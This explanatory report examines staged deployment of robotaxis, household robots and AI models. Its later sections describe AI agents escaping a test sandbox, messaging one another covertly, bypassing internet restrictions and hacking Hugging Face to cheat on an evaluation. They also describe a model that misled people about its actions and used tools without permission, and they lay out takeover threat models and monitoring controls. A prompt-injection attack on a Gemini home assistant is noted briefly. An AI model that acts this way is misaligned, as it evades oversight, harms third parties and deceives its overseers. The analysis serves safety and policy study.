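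A weakness of adding machines to a city one at a time is that each may be safe in its own tests, yet they may still fail together because they share a power supply, a phone network or the same few people to call for help. Engineers call two systems coupled when trouble in one affects the other. Coupling tends not to show in the record of any single machine.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed.

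Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution when its service was small. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind.

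Some invented numbers show how quickly that can happen. Suppose 800 cars each send a request for help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute in all, and the company has enough staff to answer 40 a minute. Then the traffic lights go out, and each moving car sends a request every ten minutes, which at first makes 80 a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are standing still, each waiting ten minutes for an answer. This can happen without a fault in any car or a mistake by any assistant. If the fleet doubles to 1,600 and the staff doesn't grow, still only 400 cars can be moving, and the number standing still triples to 1,200.

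In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise well above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and Waymo notes that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. It also reported at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

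*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a Muni public transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

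Firefighters heading to the substation also found a Waymo in their way. This was at about 2:20 p.m., well before the backlog, so the dark signals may not have been the cause. But city supervisor Bilal Mahmood had good reason to describe "a compounding loop of unfortunate incidents", in which fires caused power cuts, the cuts hampered the cars, and the cars hampered the crews (Hoodline, 2025). Some robotaxis blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

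The crash statistics in the previous section could not have predicted any of this, because they add up miles as though each car's problems were independent. A hundred million safe miles on days when the traffic lights work are very little evidence about a day when they all fail together. A staged expansion can miss the problem for the same reason. Waymo's checks worked in every small power cut, so the fleet kept growing until a large one came. There had been some warning about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during an earlier emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

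Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark part of the map as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue by letting the cars decide more for themselves. The company had relied on human help for safety, but this became a bottleneck once the fleet was large enough. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that regulators should set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

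San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, have city agencies review them, and test them in joint exercises. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. SFCTA reported that, at a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. That ratio largely determines how long the queue would be in another power cut. A stage gate for a fleet could take the ratio into account, for example by requiring the company to show that it could answer its cars' requests for help within a minute if every signal in the city failed.

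People still oversee all the systems at once, which was the work that mattered most that evening. No city is known to have given an AI authority over its transport, power and emergency services together, or the final decision on whether to evacuate a district or which fire gets the last available engine. Cities have let automated systems run trains on closed tracks, set the length of green lights and, under state permits, do some of the driving. San Francisco's emergency centre relied on a telephone hotline to reach Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet on the city's streets. When the hotline failed, the mayor contacted the company himself.

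## Whether running a car or a home takes general intelligence

Cities early on automated machines with small, well-defined jobs, such as metro trains and traffic lights. Roads and homes are messier, and a machine may need to understand the world about as broadly as a person does to cope with them. If so, a company that set out only to build driverless cars would have to build AGI to finish them, and developing AI one domain at a time would lead to AGI anyway. If a narrower machine can cope, a country could have driverless cars and household robots and still refuse to build AGI, as Aguirre and von Wendt would like.

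A car might need general intelligence on board. But it might be enough for developers to use a general model while building the car's software, or for the car to contact a person when it can't handle a situation. Building driverless cars makes AGI unavoidable only if neither a general model short of AGI nor a person on call is enough.

### The argument from rare situations

Most driving is routine, and software with good sensors handles it. Unusual situations are harder, such as a child's paddling pool blowing across the road or a police officer directing traffic the wrong way round a roundabout. People who have never seen either usually manage, because they know that a paddling pool is soft, that a child may be running after it, and that an officer's directions override road signs. A program trained only on past driving lacks this knowledge unless its data included something similar.

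Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in July 2021 that general self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", according to Hypebeast's *Elon Musk Admits That Full-Self Driving Is a Hard Problem To Solve*. He reasoned that the road system suits brains and eyes, or "biological neural nets with optical imagers", according to Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. By December 2023 he had said that "all roads lead to AGI" and that Tesla was building a "mini AGI" for its cars, according to CryptoSlate's *Musk claims Tesla developing efficient ‘mini AGI’ for self-driving car future*.

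He has also said nearly the opposite. Gizmodo Australia quoted him as seeing "no fundamental challenges remaining" for Level 5, only many small problems and a long tail of rare ones. A "mini AGI" that could only drive would not be AGI by Aguirre's definition or OpenAI's. Judging how a plastic bag will move in the wind is part of "real-world AI", but it is very different from most cognitive work.

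Whether driving data can replace a person's broad understanding depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. Suppose a car meets something odd every 10,000 miles. There might be 1,000 kinds of odd situation that each turn up once in 10 million miles, or 100,000 kinds that each turn up once in a billion. If k is the average distance between two cases of the same kind, the chance that a fleet has never met that kind after m miles is about

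e^(−m/k).

After 100 million miles, a fleet facing 1,000 kinds has very probably met them all, since the chance of having missed any given kind is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. For a fleet facing 100,000 kinds, that chance is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, so it still hasn't met about 90% of them, and one of its cars meets a kind new to the whole fleet about every 11,000 miles. The roads would seem equally strange to a passenger in both cases, but data would solve the problem for the first fleet and help the second very little.

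Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In January 2026 Musk said that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). A fleet driving that far would encounter nearly all of the 100,000 kinds. If he is right, driving needs an enormous amount of experience, which a company can collect without building anything that understands the world beyond the road.

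### Making the problem smaller

A driving company can also avoid much of the problem. Waymo maps an area in detail before opening a service there, so the car has a record of the lanes, kerbs and signals and can use its sensors mainly for things that move or have changed. In a limited area, engineers can study the strangest junctions one at a time. Limits on weather and speed rule out other difficult situations.

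The most useful simplification is that a Level 4 car doesn't have to work out what to do about every strange object, as long as it detects that something is beyond its abilities and stops somewhere safe. This requires much less than general intelligence, but it is still difficult. Some of the Waymo cars that drove into freeway roadworks failed to recognise them at all, so they didn't stop. A stop that is safe for the passenger can also be dangerous for somebody else, as it was when stopped cars blocked ambulances.

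In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a self-described outsider bets that, with equal data and computing, 1,000 specialised networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military task. One of the essay's examples is driverless cars, which had a better safety record than the average person and did not have an enormous general model on board.

Waymo's history supports the essay. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, using AI that nobody would have called general. With maps, a limited area and human help, that AI was enough to drive in at least one sunny city with wide streets. It is less clear whether the same software could have worked in 15 markets, because Waymo changed it a great deal as it expanded.

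### People on call

The remote staff who help Waymo's cars might supply the general intelligence that the cars lack. If the cars work only because a person answers whenever something strange happens, Waymo hasn't shown that driving can be done without general intelligence.

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistance staff, and someone who is free and trained for that type of request reviews it. This person might say whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software controls the car throughout and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software usually resolves the problem before one arrives. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

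In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their replies differed mainly on whether staff could ever move a vehicle themselves. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, ruled this out (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table also draws on the other companies' replies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Whether they can move the vehicle |
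|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its usual behaviour | No |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which by February they had done only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

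The companies prefer advice to remote driving partly because signals take time to travel. At Motional, another of the seven, information took about 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 to return, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A car at 30 mph covers about five metres in those 380 milliseconds, and the person's reaction time adds to that distance. The delay matters much less if the person is only answering a question, because the car can still brake for a cyclist while it waits. Tesla's 10 mph limit also reduces the risk from the delay.

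All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, since the car resolves most of them itself. That argument has some merit, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's driving plan, a figure that would leave out requests the car resolved itself.

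Some of the answer can be worked out from other figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars driving more than four million miles a week. That is about 23,800 miles an hour. Seventy people have 252,000 seconds of attention to give in an hour, so even if they never paused, they could give each mile only

252,000 / 23,800 ≈ 10.6 seconds.

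A car that averages 15 mph takes four minutes to drive a mile. At that speed, the assistants attended to Waymo's cars for at most about 4% of the cars' driving time in February, and probably much less, so people were certainly not driving the cars in secret.

But a few seconds of help can matter a great deal. If each car had needed a person only once every 100 miles, Waymo's fleet would still have got stuck 40,000 times a week without that help. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called for rules on remote assistance, as saying that if people knew how often staff stepped in, they would see "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are". Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Tesla told California's regulator its remote staff deal only with unusual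 cases, such as unexpected closures and emergency scenes. The argument about rare situations concerns these same cases.

The car's ability to reject bad advice is also limited. Its software can check whether a suggested path would hit something, but the Waymo that got a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin had no independent way to check that answer, because its software had not been able to answer the question with confidence.

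Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman expects people to play a part in how self-driving cars behave "for the foreseeable future", according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill with standards and reporting requirements for remote assistance.

### General models inside driving software

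Driving software used to consist mainly of separate programs that detected objects, predicted their movements and planned a route between them, with many handwritten rules. Companies have since replaced much of this with large neural networks, some of which began as general models.

In early 2024, Tesla gave customers a version of its driving system in which networks trained on video from its cars replaced what Musk said were more than 300,000 lines of code. Wayve, a London company, has long trained a single network to go from camera images to driving. One of its research models, LINGO-2, can describe in words what it is doing and why, which requires some knowledge of language as well as roads.

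Waymo has been the most open about borrowing from a general model. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini that took in camera images and written instructions and produced the car's path as text. It could handle only a few images at a time, did not use Waymo's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing. In December 2025 Waymo said that the software in its taxis came from a large driving model with two main parts. One reacts quickly to what the sensors detect. The other, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead, where the road may be clear but a sensible driver would take another road.

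According to the paddling-pool argument, a driving program lacks almost exactly this knowledge. Gemini learned about fire from text and pictures mostly unrelated to driving, and Waymo could use that knowledge without waiting for its cars to pass hundreds of burning vehicles.

The finished product is still narrow. Waymo uses its large model to train a smaller one that can run fast enough in the car. The smaller model takes in sensor readings and produces a path for the next few seconds, which separate software checks. It can't do unrelated tasks, such as filling in a tax return. Drexler similarly argued that a finished AI service need not contain the system that built it.

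But using such a model does tie Waymo to the developers of general AI. Waymo would lose a useful tool if a law banned models as broad as Gemini, although its first driverless service ran without one. It could keep using these models if the law banned only AGI.

For roads, the evidence therefore favours keeping the two projects apart. Waymo has carried the public for six years with cars that are far from general, and its staff could give them only a few seconds of attention per mile. Driving would look much more dependent on general intelligence if the figures that the companies are withholding showed that people's answers changed a car's plan every few miles, and that the rate hardly fell as the software improved. Another test is how Waymo fixes the trouble around roadworks that has twice forced it to stop driverless freeway rides. If more examples of roadworks are enough, the narrow approach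 will gain support. If the cars need a model that can reason broadly about what a road crew is trying to do, Musk's phrase "a large part of real-world AI" will seem about right.

### From thermostats to talking assistants

Things happen more slowly in a home than on a road, mistakes matter less, and a robot that can't tell what to do can usually just stop. In most other ways, a home is harder for a machine. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)*, a survey of AI models for robots, contrasts homes with factories, noting that a household robot has to understand ordinary speech, handle unfamiliar objects and complete long, multi-step jobs. Homes also have no equivalent of lane markings, and families keep items such as cutlery in different places.

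The first successful home machines avoided nearly all of this. Nest's thermostat, released in 2011, learned when a household wanted heat but controlled only the heating. The early Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from 2002, could clean an unfamiliar room without recognizing the furniture. When it bumped into a chair, it turned and carried on. These machines needed very little intelligence because their makers gave each one a single job and a design that made most mistakes harmless.

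Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, which both reached customers in 2025, use a general language model to control such devices. Older voice assistants worked best with a fairly fixed phrase, such as "set the heating to 20 degrees". A user can tell the new ones that the baby is asleep and the bedroom feels cold. The model then picks a device that could help and a command for it, and ordinary software carries the command out. The assistant can talk about almost anything but can act only through whatever the household has connected.

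This arrangement has made homes more flexible, but also easier to misuse. In 2025, security researchers in Israel showed that an outsider could manipulate Google's Gemini assistant into operating devices in a home, including lights, shutters and a boiler. Google said it had strengthened its defences. A thermostat that accepts only a temperature gives an attacker far fewer ways to misuse it than an assistant that can act on almost any sentence. A device that enforces its own limits, like the backup thermostat in the earlier heating example, would still offer some protection.

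### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Thermostats and talking assistants can't do physical chores such as picking up a sock. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, tested how much a single model could do. The model, also called π0.5, controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It sets 18 or 19 quantities 50 times a second, while a car's software mainly controls steering and speed.

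The company had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in around 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot, laboratory tasks, and captioned pictures and questions from the web. The researchers then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots did ordinary tidying, such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took two to five minutes and was tried ten times. The researchers scored the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home.

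They also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock rooms. Performance generally improved with more homes, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves. For these chores, then, being in an unfamiliar home made almost no difference. The remaining mistakes must mostly have had other causes, and data from still more homes might not remove them. Some were rather basic, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away, or losing sight of a spill behind the robot's own arm.

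When the researchers removed the web data, the robot was not significantly worse at ordinary tidying, but it did much worse with kinds of object that were missing from its robot training. General knowledge therefore helped most with the unfamiliar, which fits the argument about rare situations. But it was not enough by itself. When GPT-4 chose the robot's next step, the results were the worst of any method compared, although GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than π0.5. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might do better.

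Narrower robot models can also work in new places. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru and colleagues (2024) trained five separate models for short jobs such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin. These averaged 90% success in places the robot had never been, with a general AI model checking each attempt and making the robot retry if it had failed.

A robot that succeeds at each action 90% of the time will usually fail at least once during a long chore. If clearing a table takes 20 actions, the robot gets through all of them without a failure in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts. To do so 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% success on each action. A robot that notices its failures and recovers can manage with a lower rate, but someone still has to deal with any damage, such as a broken glass.

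Physical Intelligence's newer model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is stronger evidence for generality. It roughly matched separate specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster than they were at the last two. It also folded shirts with a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot. In four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen before, it followed instructions of three to six steps much better than π0.5 did.

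However, part of the general model's skill came from the narrow ones. Ai and colleagues had trained it on recordings of earlier models doing tasks, including the narrow models, and it performed worse without them. It also needed help with some new jobs. A person had to talk it through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example. Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests on its own models.

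π0.7 also weakens a claim in *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*. The essay holds that a specialised network is safe from rebellion once its developer stops training it, because it can't remember which steps of a plan it has finished. But π0.7 receives several seconds of past camera images along with the current view, and it can replace a bin bag from start to finish. A model can keep track of a job without any further training.

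### Robots on sale

Robots that people can buy still rely heavily on human operators. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. If Neo can't do a chore, its owner can book a time for a 1X employee to do it by remote control, and the company can use the session to train its AI. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo before the launch, a person controlled it for every task she saw.

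A Waymo assistant answers a question in seconds and moves on to another car, whereas Neo's operator has to stay for the whole chore. If an operator spends half an hour loading a dishwasher, the household has in effect hired a remote cleaner, and it has also let a stranger see into its kitchen. 1X says the owner decides when an operator may connect and which rooms are off limits. The arrangement might still be worthwhile if each session made the next one shorter, so the operator's minutes per chore would be a good measure of Neo's progress.

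For homes, the evidence suggests that a robot needs a broad model to do most of the housework. Single-purpose machines do well at single jobs, but people would want one robot for hundreds of jobs, and general training has helped most with unfamiliar objects. This is still far from showing that homes need AGI. π0.7 has only about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its core is Gemma 3, a small model that Google lets anyone download, so robot makers could keep using it even if every laboratory stopped working towards AGI.

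How robots overcome their remaining mistakes may show whether a small general model is enough. If they become reliable mainly through more practice at housework, with the same model, a country could have household robots without going any further towards AGI. If practice stops helping and only a much more capable general model can prevent mistakes such as broken glasses, companies that want to sell household robots will have a strong reason to want AGI too. Separate single-job models that could keep an unfamiliar home tidy for a month, with no general model to direct or check them, would support von Wendt's case more than anything robot makers have yet shown.

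## Whether lessons from early systems hold for later ones

Developing a system in stages protects people only if what the developer learns at one stage is still true at the next. The maker of a home heating controller can expect a winter in 300 flats to be a useful guide to a winter in 3,000, because water freezes at the same temperature in all of them. This is harder to count on with a system on its way to AGI, because the system itself changes most between stages. OpenAI's policy of releasing in steps assumes that progress is gradual enough for the lessons to last, an assumption that some of the people who most fear AGI reject.

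Lessons can fail to carry over in three ways. A hazard may appear only above some level of ability. A system may behave differently when somebody is testing it. Or the harm may happen before release, while the developer is still training the system or using it internally.

A hazard can appear suddenly even if ability rises smoothly. Suppose an AI has to get five steps right in a row to break into a well-defended computer, and four successive models manage each step 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their chances of completing all five are 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. A tester who gives each model 20 attempts will probably see no break-ins from the first, has about an even chance of seeing none from the second, and should expect about 12 from the fourth. A tester who scores each step separately will see the danger coming, but has to know in advance which steps matter.

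Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI might learn to behave differently under test from training that rewards whatever the graders can see.

Before release, the risk of harm comes mostly from AI that can act through a computer. An AI agent inside a laboratory can affect the outside world as soon as it reaches the internet, whereas a driving program in a simulator can't injure anyone.

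### An AI that could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the strongest reason to doubt that lessons from early systems will hold for later ones. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into two periods, Before and After. An AI in the Before period cannot kill everyone or resist its makers' attempts to change its goals, but in the After period it could succeed, so it must never try. Developers therefore have to align the AI (give it goals that are safe for people) while it is weak, and the alignment has to hold once it is strong.

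*A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of the book, reproduces a longer version of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who want to know whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator. They could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

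Researchers might instead try to read the AI's thoughts, or build a simulation that convinces it that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this relies on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that the only full test of the theory is to give an AI a real chance to seize power. The theory would also have to stay true while the AI developed into a superintelligence, and perhaps designed successors unlike itself. The designers of space probes sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they can't reproduce on Earth, but they understand the physics very well, and nobody understands AI to that standard. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that failing on "the first really dangerous try is fatal".

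The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Suppose an AI with its own goals values taking control at 100, getting caught at −50 and doing nothing at 0. If its chance of success is p, it gains by acting only when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above one third. If p rises from 1% to 5%, 15% and then 40% over four generations, the first three behave well and the fourth doesn't, although they all have the same goals. The developer would have gone into the fourth generation with three good results.

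### The reply from gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), including that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn from earlier failures. Researchers can produce small versions of the failures they fear, such as an AI that behaves well only to deceive its makers, and study them in advance. Developers can also keep training a system as it improves, so a safety method doesn't have to work across one enormous jump in intelligence. Training constantly rewards impressive work, which makes it hard for a model to conceal its abilities for long. Christiano therefore expects that before any AI can overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones will have done something alarming or greatly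 sped up research, including research on safety.

An alignment researcher in the discussion of the book replaces Bob with a long series of Bobs. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and one eventually becomes mayor of a real town. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it far more likely that people would see increasingly large failures. If disaster still followed, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

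If a deceptive AI reveals its deception in 1% of the situations where it could, its chance of getting through 500 of them undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This calculation assumes that the situations are independent, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses and conceal their deception in the same way, so 500 situations may amount to only a few independent trials. A developer that trains away every sign of deception it detects may also be left with a model that shows only signs the developer can't detect.

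Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, but it would not feel slow. By his definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling alone requires growth of about 19% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Christiano thinks AI could go from having large effects on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, with "a real chance that it's months".

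World output may also be a poor guide to whether AI itself progressed gradually, according to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows 3% a year. The whole economy is only 16% larger after two years, but it grows 80% in the third year and more than fivefold in the fourth, even though AI's growth rate never changed. The first one-year doubling of output begins before any four-year doubling is complete, and it ends only about two months after the first four-year doubling does, so the slower doubling would give almost no warning of the faster one.

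Christiano's concession about companies is the most important one for staged development. He expects that they will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it. The maker of a robotaxi that keeps crashing has to fix it or close, but an AI that occasionally exceeds its instructions may still sell very well, so its maker could ignore the lessons from its failures.

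### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's experience in 2026 was an unplanned test of both arguments. In July, AI agents that the company was evaluating for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

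| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared system |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the system, and OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, but agents regain internet access and a way to exchange messages |
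| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and obtain some private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects its agents' activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which was an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents looked for answers on other companies' computers. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they had misjudged how OpenAI would score it, so they gained nothing from the attack. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

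The clearest failure here was that the model caused harm before anyone had proposed releasing it, so a gate on public release could not have stopped the attack. OpenAI had also left out many of its product safeguards so that it could measure what the models could do. It later found that the usual ChatGPT setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this evaluation. If its current monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

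So the setting also made a great difference to behaviour but, unlike in the Volkswagen case, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use. A company that judged its agents by the finished product would have badly underestimated how dangerously they behaved in its own laboratory.

The evidence for a sudden threshold is weaker. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment had both increased during the run. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The warning signs therefore grew gradually, as Christiano would expect, and OpenAI could have measured them at the time.

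### What OpenAI did about it

Supporters of learning by stages can find much support in what OpenAI did next. It locked away the research model and announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also began to require that its stronger models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they used tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

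OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that it had designed to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the model sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more inclined than its predecessors to mislead people about what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer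 conference, when announcing a new model would have been most useful to it.

In this case a release gate worked as it should. The problem resembled the one in July, which suggests that OpenAI knew by then what to look for. The model was attractive because it was persistent, and a similar persistence had driven the agents to attack another company rather than abandon an impossible task.

In May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant. They repaired the damage and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* stressed the company's own conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI disclosed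 the breach publicly five days after Hugging Face did.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covered the attack but not May and June, when a better response might have prevented it.

The new controls did not stop every escape either. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The harm was far smaller than in July and the response much quicker, so the company had learned something about responding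 to escapes but not yet how to prevent them.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a lesson learned in one situation may not carry over to a related one. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's simulation based on the July break-in, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often had. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off. There, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two simulations differ too much to compare their rates directly. But Astra did better than Sol in the situation OpenAI had just studied and worse in the related one, so a developer that relied only on OpenAI's result would have thought the problem largely solved.

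These events are evidence against using public release as the main stage gate, but not against gates in general. California requires a company to hold a permit before it tests a driverless car on public roads, not just before it sells rides. The equivalent for AI would apply before a company trains a powerful model or tests one internally. It might require the company to first isolate the agents, turn on monitoring, and name a person who can stop the run. OpenAI has since adopted parts of this, but it decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

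### How smooth progress has been

AI has improved fairly steadily on broad measures, without the large jumps that would probably make lessons from one model of little use for the next. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the latest gains are close to that.

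METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. The alignment researcher in the discussion of the book assumed that the horizon quadruples every year, and expected noticeable gaps between an AI that matches one expert hacker, one that matches a team and one that matches a powerful state. More recent estimates are that it doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold a year. At that speed there would still be intermediate stages, but less time to study each.

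METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell whether the newest models follow the trend. Epoch's index averages many tests, so it can rise steadily while one dangerous skill improves sharply. Neither measure tracks whether safety methods still work. Epoch's index was rising at roughly its usual rate when the break-in at Hugging Face happened, so nobody could have predicted the break-in from it.

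In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. They recommend monitoring that can detect a break in the trend instead of just extending it, and say planners should decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first may be close. If the length of task that AI can complete half the time doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in a little over nine months, although a system that succeeds half the time is not dependable.

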